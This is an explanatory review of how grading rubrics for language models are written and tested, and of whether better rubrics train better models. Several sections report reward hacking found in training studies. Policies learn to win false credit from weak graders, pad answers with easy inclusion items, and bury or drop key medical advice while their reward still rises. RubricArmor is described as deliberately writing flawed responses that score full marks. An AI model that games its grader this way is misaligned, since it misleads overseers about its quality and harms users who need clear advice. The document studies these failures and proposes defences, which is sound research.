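Selecting and revising drafts can bring a generated rubric's rankings closer to those of an expert's rubric. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had GPT-5.1 write five drafts for each task and kept the one that best separated a strong model's responses from a weak model's. Their system then looked for missing requirements and removed misleading criteria. They scored eight new responses per task with the generated rubric and with an expert's, and measured the rank correlation between the scores. Across four benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.359 for a single draft, 0.393 for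 the best competing method and 0.428 for the finished rubric.

It is hard to say how good 0.428 is, because the study doesn't report how well two experts' rubrics correlate. With only eight responses, all from fairly capable models, even two sound rubrics could produce different rankings. On RubricBench, when the two responses' scores clearly differed, Rubricon's choice matched the human preference 59.8% of the time. The grading method differed from the one in the table, but there is no sign that the gap with human rubrics has closed.

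Expert rubrics are an imperfect standard too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers did not score highly under its physician-written rubrics. Where a generated rubric differs from an expert one, the difference may therefore sometimes be an improvement.

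Rubricon builds in the assumption that the stronger model usually gives the better response. It removes a criterion if the weaker model meets it noticeably more often. This will remove many bad criteria, but it could also remove "answers in under 100 words" only because the stronger model writes at length. The habits of the stronger model and of the people who trained it would then influence the rubric.

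### Using more than one author

If two authors' biases are independent and equally likely to go either way, averaging the scores from their rubrics halves the expected squared bias, for example from 0.09 to 0.045 when the typical bias is 0.3. Authors who trained at the same hospital or work for the same company will probably share some biases, so the benefit will be smaller. Averaging also requires a second rubric for every task and twice as much grading.

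RubricBench's authors wrote separate drafts too, but a senior reviewer then merged them. The reviewer kept only criteria on which the drafts agreed and removed any that seemed subjective, ambiguous or inessential. This is a good way to remove one author's quirks, but it can also remove something only one author knew. Suppose 60% of authors would include a certain valid requirement, and 20% would include a certain needless one. With two independent authors, the chance that each criterion survives is:

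| Criterion | One author | Keep if both include it | Keep if either includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid requirement | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| Needless requirement | 20% | 4% | 36% |

Requiring consensus almost always removes the needless criterion, but it also removes the valid one almost two thirds of the time. In the rice rubric, a food scientist might add the criterion about reheating because she knows that some bacterial toxins survive it. If her co-author didn't know this, a strict consensus rule would delete the rubric's most important criterion.

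When Tkachenko and colleagues pooled all five drafts, the correlation with expert rubrics rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.402, but the average rubric grew from about 21 criteria to 103. They tried two ways of having models remove the duplicates. One deleted criteria that were related but distinct, and the other left duplicates in place.

A reviewer could instead ask for the reason behind each criterion that appears in only one draft, and consult a specialist before deleting it. That takes longer and gives the reviewer a lot of power. If one person reconciles every rubric in a project, their taste becomes the new shared bias, so it helps to keep a record of the deleted criteria for others to check.

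### Writing before seeing responses

RubricBench also uses criteria whose writers had not seen the responses. A writer who has picked a favourite response may unconsciously write criteria that favour it. For instance, after reading an elegant answer about rice with a table of storage times, she might add "includes a table", although the user never asked for one.

Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare responses with an expert's answer and turn the differences into criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, so they could penalise other correct answers.

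However, rubric authors who never look at responses will miss mistakes they didn't expect. Rubricon's largest gain from a single step came from generating deliberately weak responses, having another model identify their faults, and adding criteria for any the rubric had missed. This raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. A sensible compromise is to write the first draft from the prompt alone, then use responses to find what it missed. The author should be able to justify each addition by what the user needs, without referring to the response that inspired it.

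Parmar and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for examples, which is to keep a varied pool and show each annotator a different random sample so that one pattern doesn't spread through all the data. The drawback for graders is that people who see different examples may set different thresholds for passing.

### Asking the public

Two careful experts may still have a narrow view of how a chatbot should discuss politics or sex. In 2023, Anthropic used public input to write a constitution, a set of principles for training a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the resulting model performed at least as well as the one trained on the company's own principles, but notes that the chosen principles also apply to users who disagreed with them.

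OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices, scored existing rubric items and wrote their own. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

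The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. Another model might read it differently, as the stress tests showed. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much of the agreement depends on it.

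OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns, proposed edits and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants, and separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The automated method can handle far more data, but it missed some nuances the researcher noticed, such as the importance participants would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

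OpenAI still made the final decisions. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. One reason for such a review is that participants judged each prompt separately, so they had little opportunity to consider a risk such as mass political persuasion, which appears only when millions of people use the same system. But OpenAI also chose the prompts, required participants to read English and did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views.

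The process focused on preferences that participants shared, so it could lose minority views, just as a reviewer who keeps only consensus criteria could. OpenAI says no single default will satisfy everyone and raises the possibility of several sets of defaults for people with different values. Each set would need its own rubric, and graders would need instructions on which one to use.

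## Does a better rubric train a better model?

Flaws in a rubric matter more in training than in evaluation. When a grader scores a fixed set of responses, its mistakes affect only those scores. In training, the policy learns from the scores, so if the grader mistakenly rewards something, the policy can produce it more and more often.

### One training step

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. The policy first writes a group of responses, and the grader's verdicts on each one give a rubric reward $R_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

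$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write that response again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The table shows this for four answers to the rice question, using the reward formula that gives credit for avoided faults. In the last two columns, the grader has made one mistake, accepting "soon" as a time limit:

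| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with the mistake | Advantage with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chill it within two hours and eat it within a day" | 1.00 | +1.56 | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| "Chill it within two hours. If you left it out, microwave it well" | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.42 | −0.23 |
| "Keep it in the fridge and eat it soon" | 0.33 | −0.29 | 0.58 | +0.23 |
| "If you left it out, just microwave it" | 0.00 | −1.21 | 0.00 | −1.39 |

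One wrong verdict makes training encourage the vague third answer instead of discouraging it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes the same reversal in medical training.

Only differences within the group matter, so a criterion that every answer meets, or every answer fails, adds nothing to the comparison. Sharma's and Mahmoud's formulas would also give identical advantages here, since they differ only in shift and scale.

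### Training with and without a rubric

Before rubric rewards became common, researchers were already asking how specific written standards should be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues trained chatbots with feedback from a model that judged responses by written principles. A single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", was enough to make the largest models harmless and stop them from expressing a desire for power, but more detailed principles gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

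Mu and colleagues then got good results from detailed safety rules. The model trained with their rules had an F1 score, which combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. But the two models also differed in where the reward came from, so this result doesn't show how much the detail contributed.

Gunjal and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B with rubric-based and other rewards. In the main experiment, training with prompt-specific rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31%, in relative terms, over training with a grader that rated each response from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%.

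Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed rubric for every prompt. Its four criteria were correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, and they attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires.

However, the prompt-specific rubrics also gave the grader knowledge. A language model had written them from reference answers, so a rubric for a question about treating severe acidosis stated the recommended dose of sodium bicarbonate. A smaller experiment helps separate the two effects. It used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

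| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4 points. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones, although human rubrics did much better than model-written ones on RubricBench. The differences are small and have no margins of error, so the order of the last two rows could easily change in another run.

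Training policies with the full rubrics instead of only the essential criteria raised their score slightly, from 34.9% to 37.2%. Removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting which mistakes matter is hard for models.

Inconsistent wording may be another reason. Two sample rubrics each give a weight of −1 to a criterion about a mistake. The medical criterion describes the mistake itself, a response that "does not mention" a risk, while the science criterion describes the correct behaviour, that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. If a grader reads both literally, the negative weight penalises the mistake in medicine but the correct answer in science.

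Rubrics raised the policy's score with all four graders that Gunjal and colleagues tried. The gain was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter grader, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The largest gain came from the smallest grader, but the rest do not form a trend.

The main weakness of these results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and scored the finished policies. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have looked better than it was. The multiple-choice result is a useful check because it is scored against an answer key, but it tests knowledge rather than the quality of open-ended advice.

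### What a weak grader teaches

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem by training with one grader and checking the results with others. They again trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, keeping all other settings the same.

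A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of verdicts in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They then calculated how much of that new credit, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected. If newly credited criteria carried 20 points and the panel unanimously rejected 8 of those points, the rate would be 40%. The rates were:

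| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit the weak grader gave late in training was therefore false by the panel's standard. The stronger grader still made mistakes, but they did not make up a growing share of its new credit. Larger policies did not solve the problem. With the weak grader, the medical rate for 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

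The 65% false-credit rate covers only new credit, not the policy's total reward. Some of the rise is expected, because once a policy has learned the easy lessons, mistakes can make up more of the new credit that remains. Training with the weak grader did improve the policy by the panel's scores. In medicine, the average reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then fell to 0.36 late in training.

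Scores on HealthBench, which used different rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, followed a similar pattern. The untrained model scored 21.4%. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader raised this to 29.3% after 200 steps, but the score fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Training with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. So the model gained less with the weaker grader, and its final score depended more on when training stopped.

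The panel is not a perfect reference either. On other responses labelled by medical and science experts, the panel members' macro F1 was 79.4% to 81.3%. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, at 80.2% in medicine and 80.1% in science, while GPT-4o-mini reached 76.3% and 74.5%. The two training graders were therefore closer on expert labels than the panel comparison suggests. A modest difference in ordinary grading can still grow during training, because training reinforces responses that the grader wrongly rewards. With only one training run per setting, chance could also account for part of the difference.

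### Knowing when to stop

A developer can't detect this problem from the training reward alone. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward kept rising almost until the end, even after the panel's scores began to fall. Checking every stage with three strong models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no other grader.

They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write 10 responses. Then they compared how likely the policy was to write the same text with and without the rubric:

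$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if it saw the rubric. Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak.

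In this test, the untrained model earned an average panel reward of 0.75 with the medical rubric in its prompt, about twice as much as any stage of weak-grader training achieved without the rubric. The model could already meet many of the criteria when told what they were, so much of what it had to learn from training was which requirements to expect.

### Three grading failures and what they suggest about wording

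Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. One language model described each failure and another sorted the descriptions into types. The examples and rewrites below are made up:

| Failure | Share of cases | Example | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Chill it within two hours" passes a criterion that also requires the reason | Put the instruction and the reason in separate criteria |
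| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | "Rice left out can be risky" passes "tells the user to throw it away" | Add "a general warning is not enough" |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | "Chill it promptly" passes "chill it within two hours" | Add "'promptly' does not count" |

Most half-met compound criteria had two or more required parts, and the grader accepted a response that was missing one. The grading prompt already included an instruction to return "true" only if a response met every part. That general instruction was not enough, which is a good reason to put the parts in separate criteria. But splitting them also lets the policy earn credit for one part alone, which may be wrong if that part is useless or dangerous without the others.

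Under the prompt given to graders, one example was enough to meet a criterion that used "such as", "for example" or "including". An answer that mentions only fever would therefore meet the criterion "lists warning signs, including vomiting and fever". A rubric author who wants both should write "mentions both vomiting and fever".

A more specific verb in a criterion can keep the grader from crediting content the response never stated. Fan and Yoon give the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent. The grader credited a response with asking where the patient lived, but the response had only said that guidelines vary by region. The criterion "considers the patient's location" could be read to allow that verdict, while "asks for the patient's location" describes something the grader can look for. A missing reason or qualification is also unstated content,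 and the rubric's author can give it a separate criterion.

Fan and Yoon tested the problem by having GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. When it removed the content that a criterion required but left the general statements, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When it removed only general statements, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content had little effect on the verdicts, even with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the original responses may have lacked that content, but then they should not have earned credit during training.

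Loose matching includes accepting a related idea instead of the right one and checking only the general topic. A precise value or an example that narrowly fails gives the grader less room to do either.

Both training graders had a similar mix of failures, although GPT-4o-mini had about seven times as many. This suggests that clearer wording could help with strong graders too. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policies with reworded criteria, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

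### A rubric can reward worse answers

Better grading would not fix a rubric that leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model's responses on 500 prompts. The reference panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

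The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became almost three times as long.

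This imbalance probably arises because an author can list five facts that a good answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. But the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, because the researchers didn't train another policy with more weight on avoidance.

The graders "without a rubric" also had a standard, a prompt that described five qualities, including conciseness. They were supposed to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several mistakes, and to judge factual correctness by the number of errors. A longer answer would therefore tend to get a lower score even if the same share of its claims were false. The result shows a conflict between two standards more than one between a rubric and quality itself. No humans judged the pairs, so we don't know which standard people would have preferred.

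Still, the stronger training grader also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points with the weak grader to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoidance. The overall rating there fell by only 0.24 points.

### When cheap points replace important advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the way a reward adds up criteria. It describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measuring coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' shared criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, which were not used in training.

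Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy also wrote four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

The proposed explanation is that a response can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones, as good spelling made up for missing food safety advice in the rice example. A reminder to drink water may earn as many points as a correct decision about urgent care, but it is far easier to write.

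The researchers tested for this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, gain one medical term and end up with a higher reward. The test takes few resources, and any developer could run it on a rubric.

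In further experiments, they changed one part of the training at a time:

| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
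| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The last method, called ProRubric, turns a checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding on treatment. A group earns credit only if the response meets all its requirements and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the criteria are independent, a small rise in the chance of meeting criterion $i$ raises the expected reward at a rate of

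$$\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

Here $W_k$ is the group's weight, $W$ is the total weight, and $p_j$ is the chance of meeting each other criterion in the group. If four equal criteria share a third of the total weight, meeting one of them adds 0.083 to the reward when the criteria are summed. When they are grouped, meeting one adds an average of 0.042 if the policy meets each of the other three half the time, but 0.243 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The reward therefore favours completing one group over meeting the easy criteria in several.

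These results are good evidence that the formula matters, because the grouped and overall-score versions kept the original criteria. They also fit Gunjal and colleagues' finding that one overall rating from a full checklist worked best as a reward. But with every version in the table, the policy still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, so changing the formula solved only part of the problem.

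Grouping also conflicts with the advice to split compound criteria. In these experiments, the grader returned one verdict for a whole group, which gave it more chances to overlook a missing part. A developer could have the grader check each criterion separately and use software to pass the group only if every criterion is met, although grading errors would then accumulate across the group.

### Different subjects, different results

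The medical result does not apply everywhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports comparisons in which two models chose between trained and untrained responses without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and choices that changed with the order of the responses:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
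| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both models preferred the untrained responses, and in writing they almost always preferred the trained ones. They also tended to prefer the trained responses in dialogue, though GPT-5.6 Luna did so only slightly. In science, their preferences were opposite. A preference without a rubric is therefore not a neutral measure of quality, because each model applies its own criteria for a good answer.

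Subjects also differ in how easily a policy can earn points by naming things. Medical criteria often reward a response for naming an item. Science criteria more often require a derivation, so naming a term earned no detectable reward. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the science reward, which may explain why appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science under the weighted sum. Appropriateness rose by 16.0 points on writing tasks, and the researchers have no firm explanation for the rise.

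ProRubric did worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where users often want a broad answer. A penalty for extra material could make a literature review worse, even though it suits an answer to a worried parent.

### Changing the target during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but removes a random selection of them from the reward at each training step, so a policy that relies on one easy criterion doesn't earn points for it every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps comparisons among them fair.

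They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on separate benchmarks. These are the scores that Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, late in training | Science, best | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
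| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the best point. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points above the late score with dropout. But dropout requires no extra grading, while finding that peak takes some independent check, and Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

The gains were smaller or uneven for the smaller models, and removing half the medical criteria did not improve the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, removing 60% of the criteria made the late score slightly worse than removing none. Each setting had only one run, so the exact best removal rate is uncertain.

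Near-duplicate criteria make random removal less effective. If two criteria both reward clear headings and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Dropout does more to stop a model from exploiting its grader than to fix a badly designed rubric. If no criterion penalises false claims, randomly removing other criteria won't add one. Claude scored the responses with the benchmarks' own rubrics, so it could have missed faults that those rubrics leave out.

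### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tried to find a rubric's gaps before the policy could. In RubricArmor, a model writes a bad response that still meets every criterion. A grader confirms that the response gets full marks, and another model confirms that it has a serious fault. A third model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. It repeats this up to seven times, stopping early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

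In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checked only that the answer was Paris. A response could name Paris, place it in Asia and still get full marks. The repaired rubric also checked for that error.

To test the rubrics in training, Yang, Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 real chatbot queries and three small Qwen policies. GPT-4.1 judged the results. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The next table compares each method's accuracy at scoring preferred responses higher with the trained policies' win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over the three policies. The win rate includes a correction for response length:

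| Source of rubrics | Accuracy on preferences | Average win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to a model | 70.1% | 30.1% |
| TICK | 71.0% | 29.5% |
| RocketEval | 73.0% | 30.4% |
| ChasingTail | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 33.5% |

The untrained policies averaged 28.2%. Rubrics that were better at identifying preferred responses generally trained better policies. This is the most direct evidence here that a better rubric trains a better model, but it is limited because it covers only five methods and one judge. The advantage also varied by policy. On Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor's win rate was 42.4%, compared with 41.7% for rubrics from a direct request.

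Much longer lists don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria in one test rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. But the repairs both clarified existing requirements and added missing ones, and the training results don't show how much each contributed. The method also relies on models to identify faults, and training a policy may later expose a weakness that the attacking model missed.

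### How little of the evidence isolates detail

None of these studies trained policies with shorter and longer versions of the same criteria while keeping everything else fixed. The comparison of generic and prompt-specific rubrics also changed the facts available to the grader. The comparison of essential and full rubrics changed the number of requirements. RubricArmor changed both wording and coverage.

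*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the closest experiment, a science test. It rewrote each criterion separately in the style of ProRubric's descriptions but kept the criterion's weight and the weighted sum. This recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Rewriting alone helped little in that case, but it changed the style of the criteria rather than simply making them more detailed.

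Evidence from people is just as scarce. In all five main training studies, from *Rubrics as Rewards* to *Rubric Armor*, models judged the policies' open-ended answers. Two also checked a grader or panel against expert labels, but on responses from other models. These checks are useful evidence about ordinary grading accuracy, but a policy trained on a grader's verdicts may produce errors that are rare in those responses.

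Two of the five also used tests with answer keys. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a weighted sum fell from 65.2% to 62.6% on MedQA, a medical exam, while its science counterpart rose from 41.1% to 44.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Neither change is close to the 28-point fall in medical appropriateness. An exam can show that a policy can still identify the right treatment, but not whether a parent would find it in a 10,900-character reply.

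## How can a rubric be written and tested for both readers?

An author who wants people and a model to apply the same standard can either write a single text for both or record the standard once and write a separate version for each reader.

### One text or two versions

A single text for both readers is easy to audit because there is only one document to check and every correction reaches both. When people and the model disagree, different instructions can be ruled out as the cause. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* takes this approach and tells developers to put the experts' exact rubric in the model's prompt, along with a few of the experts' graded examples. RAND's results offer some support, since having a model rewrite the experts' rubric never helped much and sometimes did serious harm.

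Separate versions of the rubric can suit each reader better. Human raters can learn the borderline cases in training, while the model's version can include those cases and specify the format for its verdicts.

The human guide and the model's prompt can end up with different rules. Suppose a developer sees the model accept "eat it soon" as a time limit and adds a sentence to its prompt, but forgets to update the human guide. Any drop in agreement between the human raters and the model will then look like the model's fault.

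To check whether a rubric's human and model versions set the same standard, one group of human raters could grade 100 answers with the human version while another grades the same answers with the model version. If the first group passes 70 answers and the second passes 50 (made-up figures), the two versions probably set different standards, regardless of how well the model applies its version.

To keep the human and model versions consistent, the developer can put every ruling about what passes in the shared standard and vary only details such as output format and practice exercises. Requiring readers of both versions to reproduce the settled verdicts on a small set of borderline answers would catch many accidental changes.

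### Inspecting the draft

Suppose a user asks, "I left cooked rice out overnight. Can I still eat it?" A rubric writer drafts the criterion "Gives an adequate warning about food poisoning." Before anyone grades with it, she can check it against a list of common faults. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, and revised the list until further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault.

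The table gives a made-up example of each fault. The kappa column shows how well the experts agreed on which rubrics had the fault. The next column shows how well the better of two models, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, matched the expert labels, using the majority label from five runs. The last column, calculated from the published fault rates, shows the F1 score of a detector that flags every rubric.

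| Fault | Example for the rice question | Experts (kappa) | Better model (F1) | Flag everything (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The advice is clear" | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Non-atomic | "Accurate, friendly and concise" as one item | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | "All storage times are correct", with no times given | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | "Cites a government website" | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
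| Missing criteria | Nothing on whether the rice is safe | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Hackable | One point per storage tip, however trivial | 0.74 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Low signal | Only "mentions rice" and "is in English" | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Redundant | "Easy to read" and "clearly written" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The word "adequate" in the draft is an example of subjective wording.

On average, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.64. That is fairly good, but it comes from only ten rubrics. The experts also seem to be the people who developed the list, so newcomers might agree less.

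The automated checks scored best at detecting subjective wording, but nearly three quarters of the rubrics had it, so flagging every rubric would have done almost as well. The checks were more useful for finding misaligned or rigid criteria. They found none of the four hackable rubrics, which is a serious gap if the rubric will supply a training reward.

Models can also disagree about which criteria are faulty, even when they apply criteria consistently. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used the same list to check physician-written criteria from HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Five models agreed on which criteria had a given fault with an average kappa of only 0.08 to 0.30, although the same models had kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 when they graded responses. The share of criteria they flagged as non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6% across models.

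An author should therefore review each flag before changing the rubric, because she may have intended the wording that the model flagged. When Dixit and Hosseini split criteria of the form "at least one of the following" into separate items, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, because an answer that met only one item no longer got full credit. The ranking of six models stayed the same, and Dixit and Hosseini say clinicians would have to decide which scoring is better.

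People who write rubrics should check especially carefully for requirements that the user never asked for. Qi and colleagues found misaligned or rigid criteria in 63% of human-written rubrics and 20% of model-written ones. Subjective wording was more common in the model-written rubrics (87% versus 53%). A later version of the list of flaws separates misaligned criteria from rigid ones and drops the low-signal category. It also adds poor weighting, such as giving a correct filename more points than the main recommendation.

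### Sorting the disagreements

An inspection can find the word "adequate", but it can't show how readers will interpret it. The author therefore has two trained raters and a model grade the same 60 answers and give a short reason for each verdict. All the figures in this example are invented. The three graders agree on 42 answers and split on 18:

| Cause | Answers | What happened | How to recognise it |
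|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 8 | One rater passes "be careful with old rice" and the other fails it | The raters split, and the text supports both readings |
| Missing convention | 6 | Both raters pass "throw it away", but the model fails it for not mentioning illness | The raters agree, but for a reason that isn't in the text |
| Grader error | 4 | The model passes three warnings about hot steam, and one rater misses a warning in the last line | The text settles the verdict once the grader looks again |

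The overall agreement figures would not show this mix. The raters agree with each other on 85% of the answers, and the model agrees with one rater on 80% and with the other on 75%.

Each cause needs its own remedy. The rubric's author has to resolve ambiguities and write down conventions. A grader error may need only a second check or a better grader, because a criterion written to prevent every possible mistake would soon become very long. But if the model often makes the same mistake, a short clarification may be worth adding.

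Missing conventions are the easiest to misidentify, because raters can also agree when they share a mistake, as two of the LFQA raters did about the SD card. Written reasons help the rubric's author tell a convention from a mistake, and Chrome for Developers recommends that experts give a reason for every label.

The same guide suggests saving time by having a model write the first labels for experts to correct. That is a bad idea at this stage because experts who see the model's verdicts may accept some they would have rejected on their own, which would hide the disagreements the author is looking for.

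### Recovering unwritten conventions

If the raters are still available, the author can ask them why they passed "throw it away". In many projects, though, only their old labels remain. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to infer the reasoning behind such labels. A reasoning model reads the guidelines and an item, such as a short story, then rates the item several times, explaining its thinking each time. The researchers keep only the attempts whose rating matches the human one.

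The researchers then use these explanations to revise the rubric. A model summarises ten explanations for each rating level and turns the common patterns into step-by-step instructions. It also extracts short criticisms from 50 explanations per level. The researchers group similar criticisms, and a model uses the most typical ones to rewrite each level's description.

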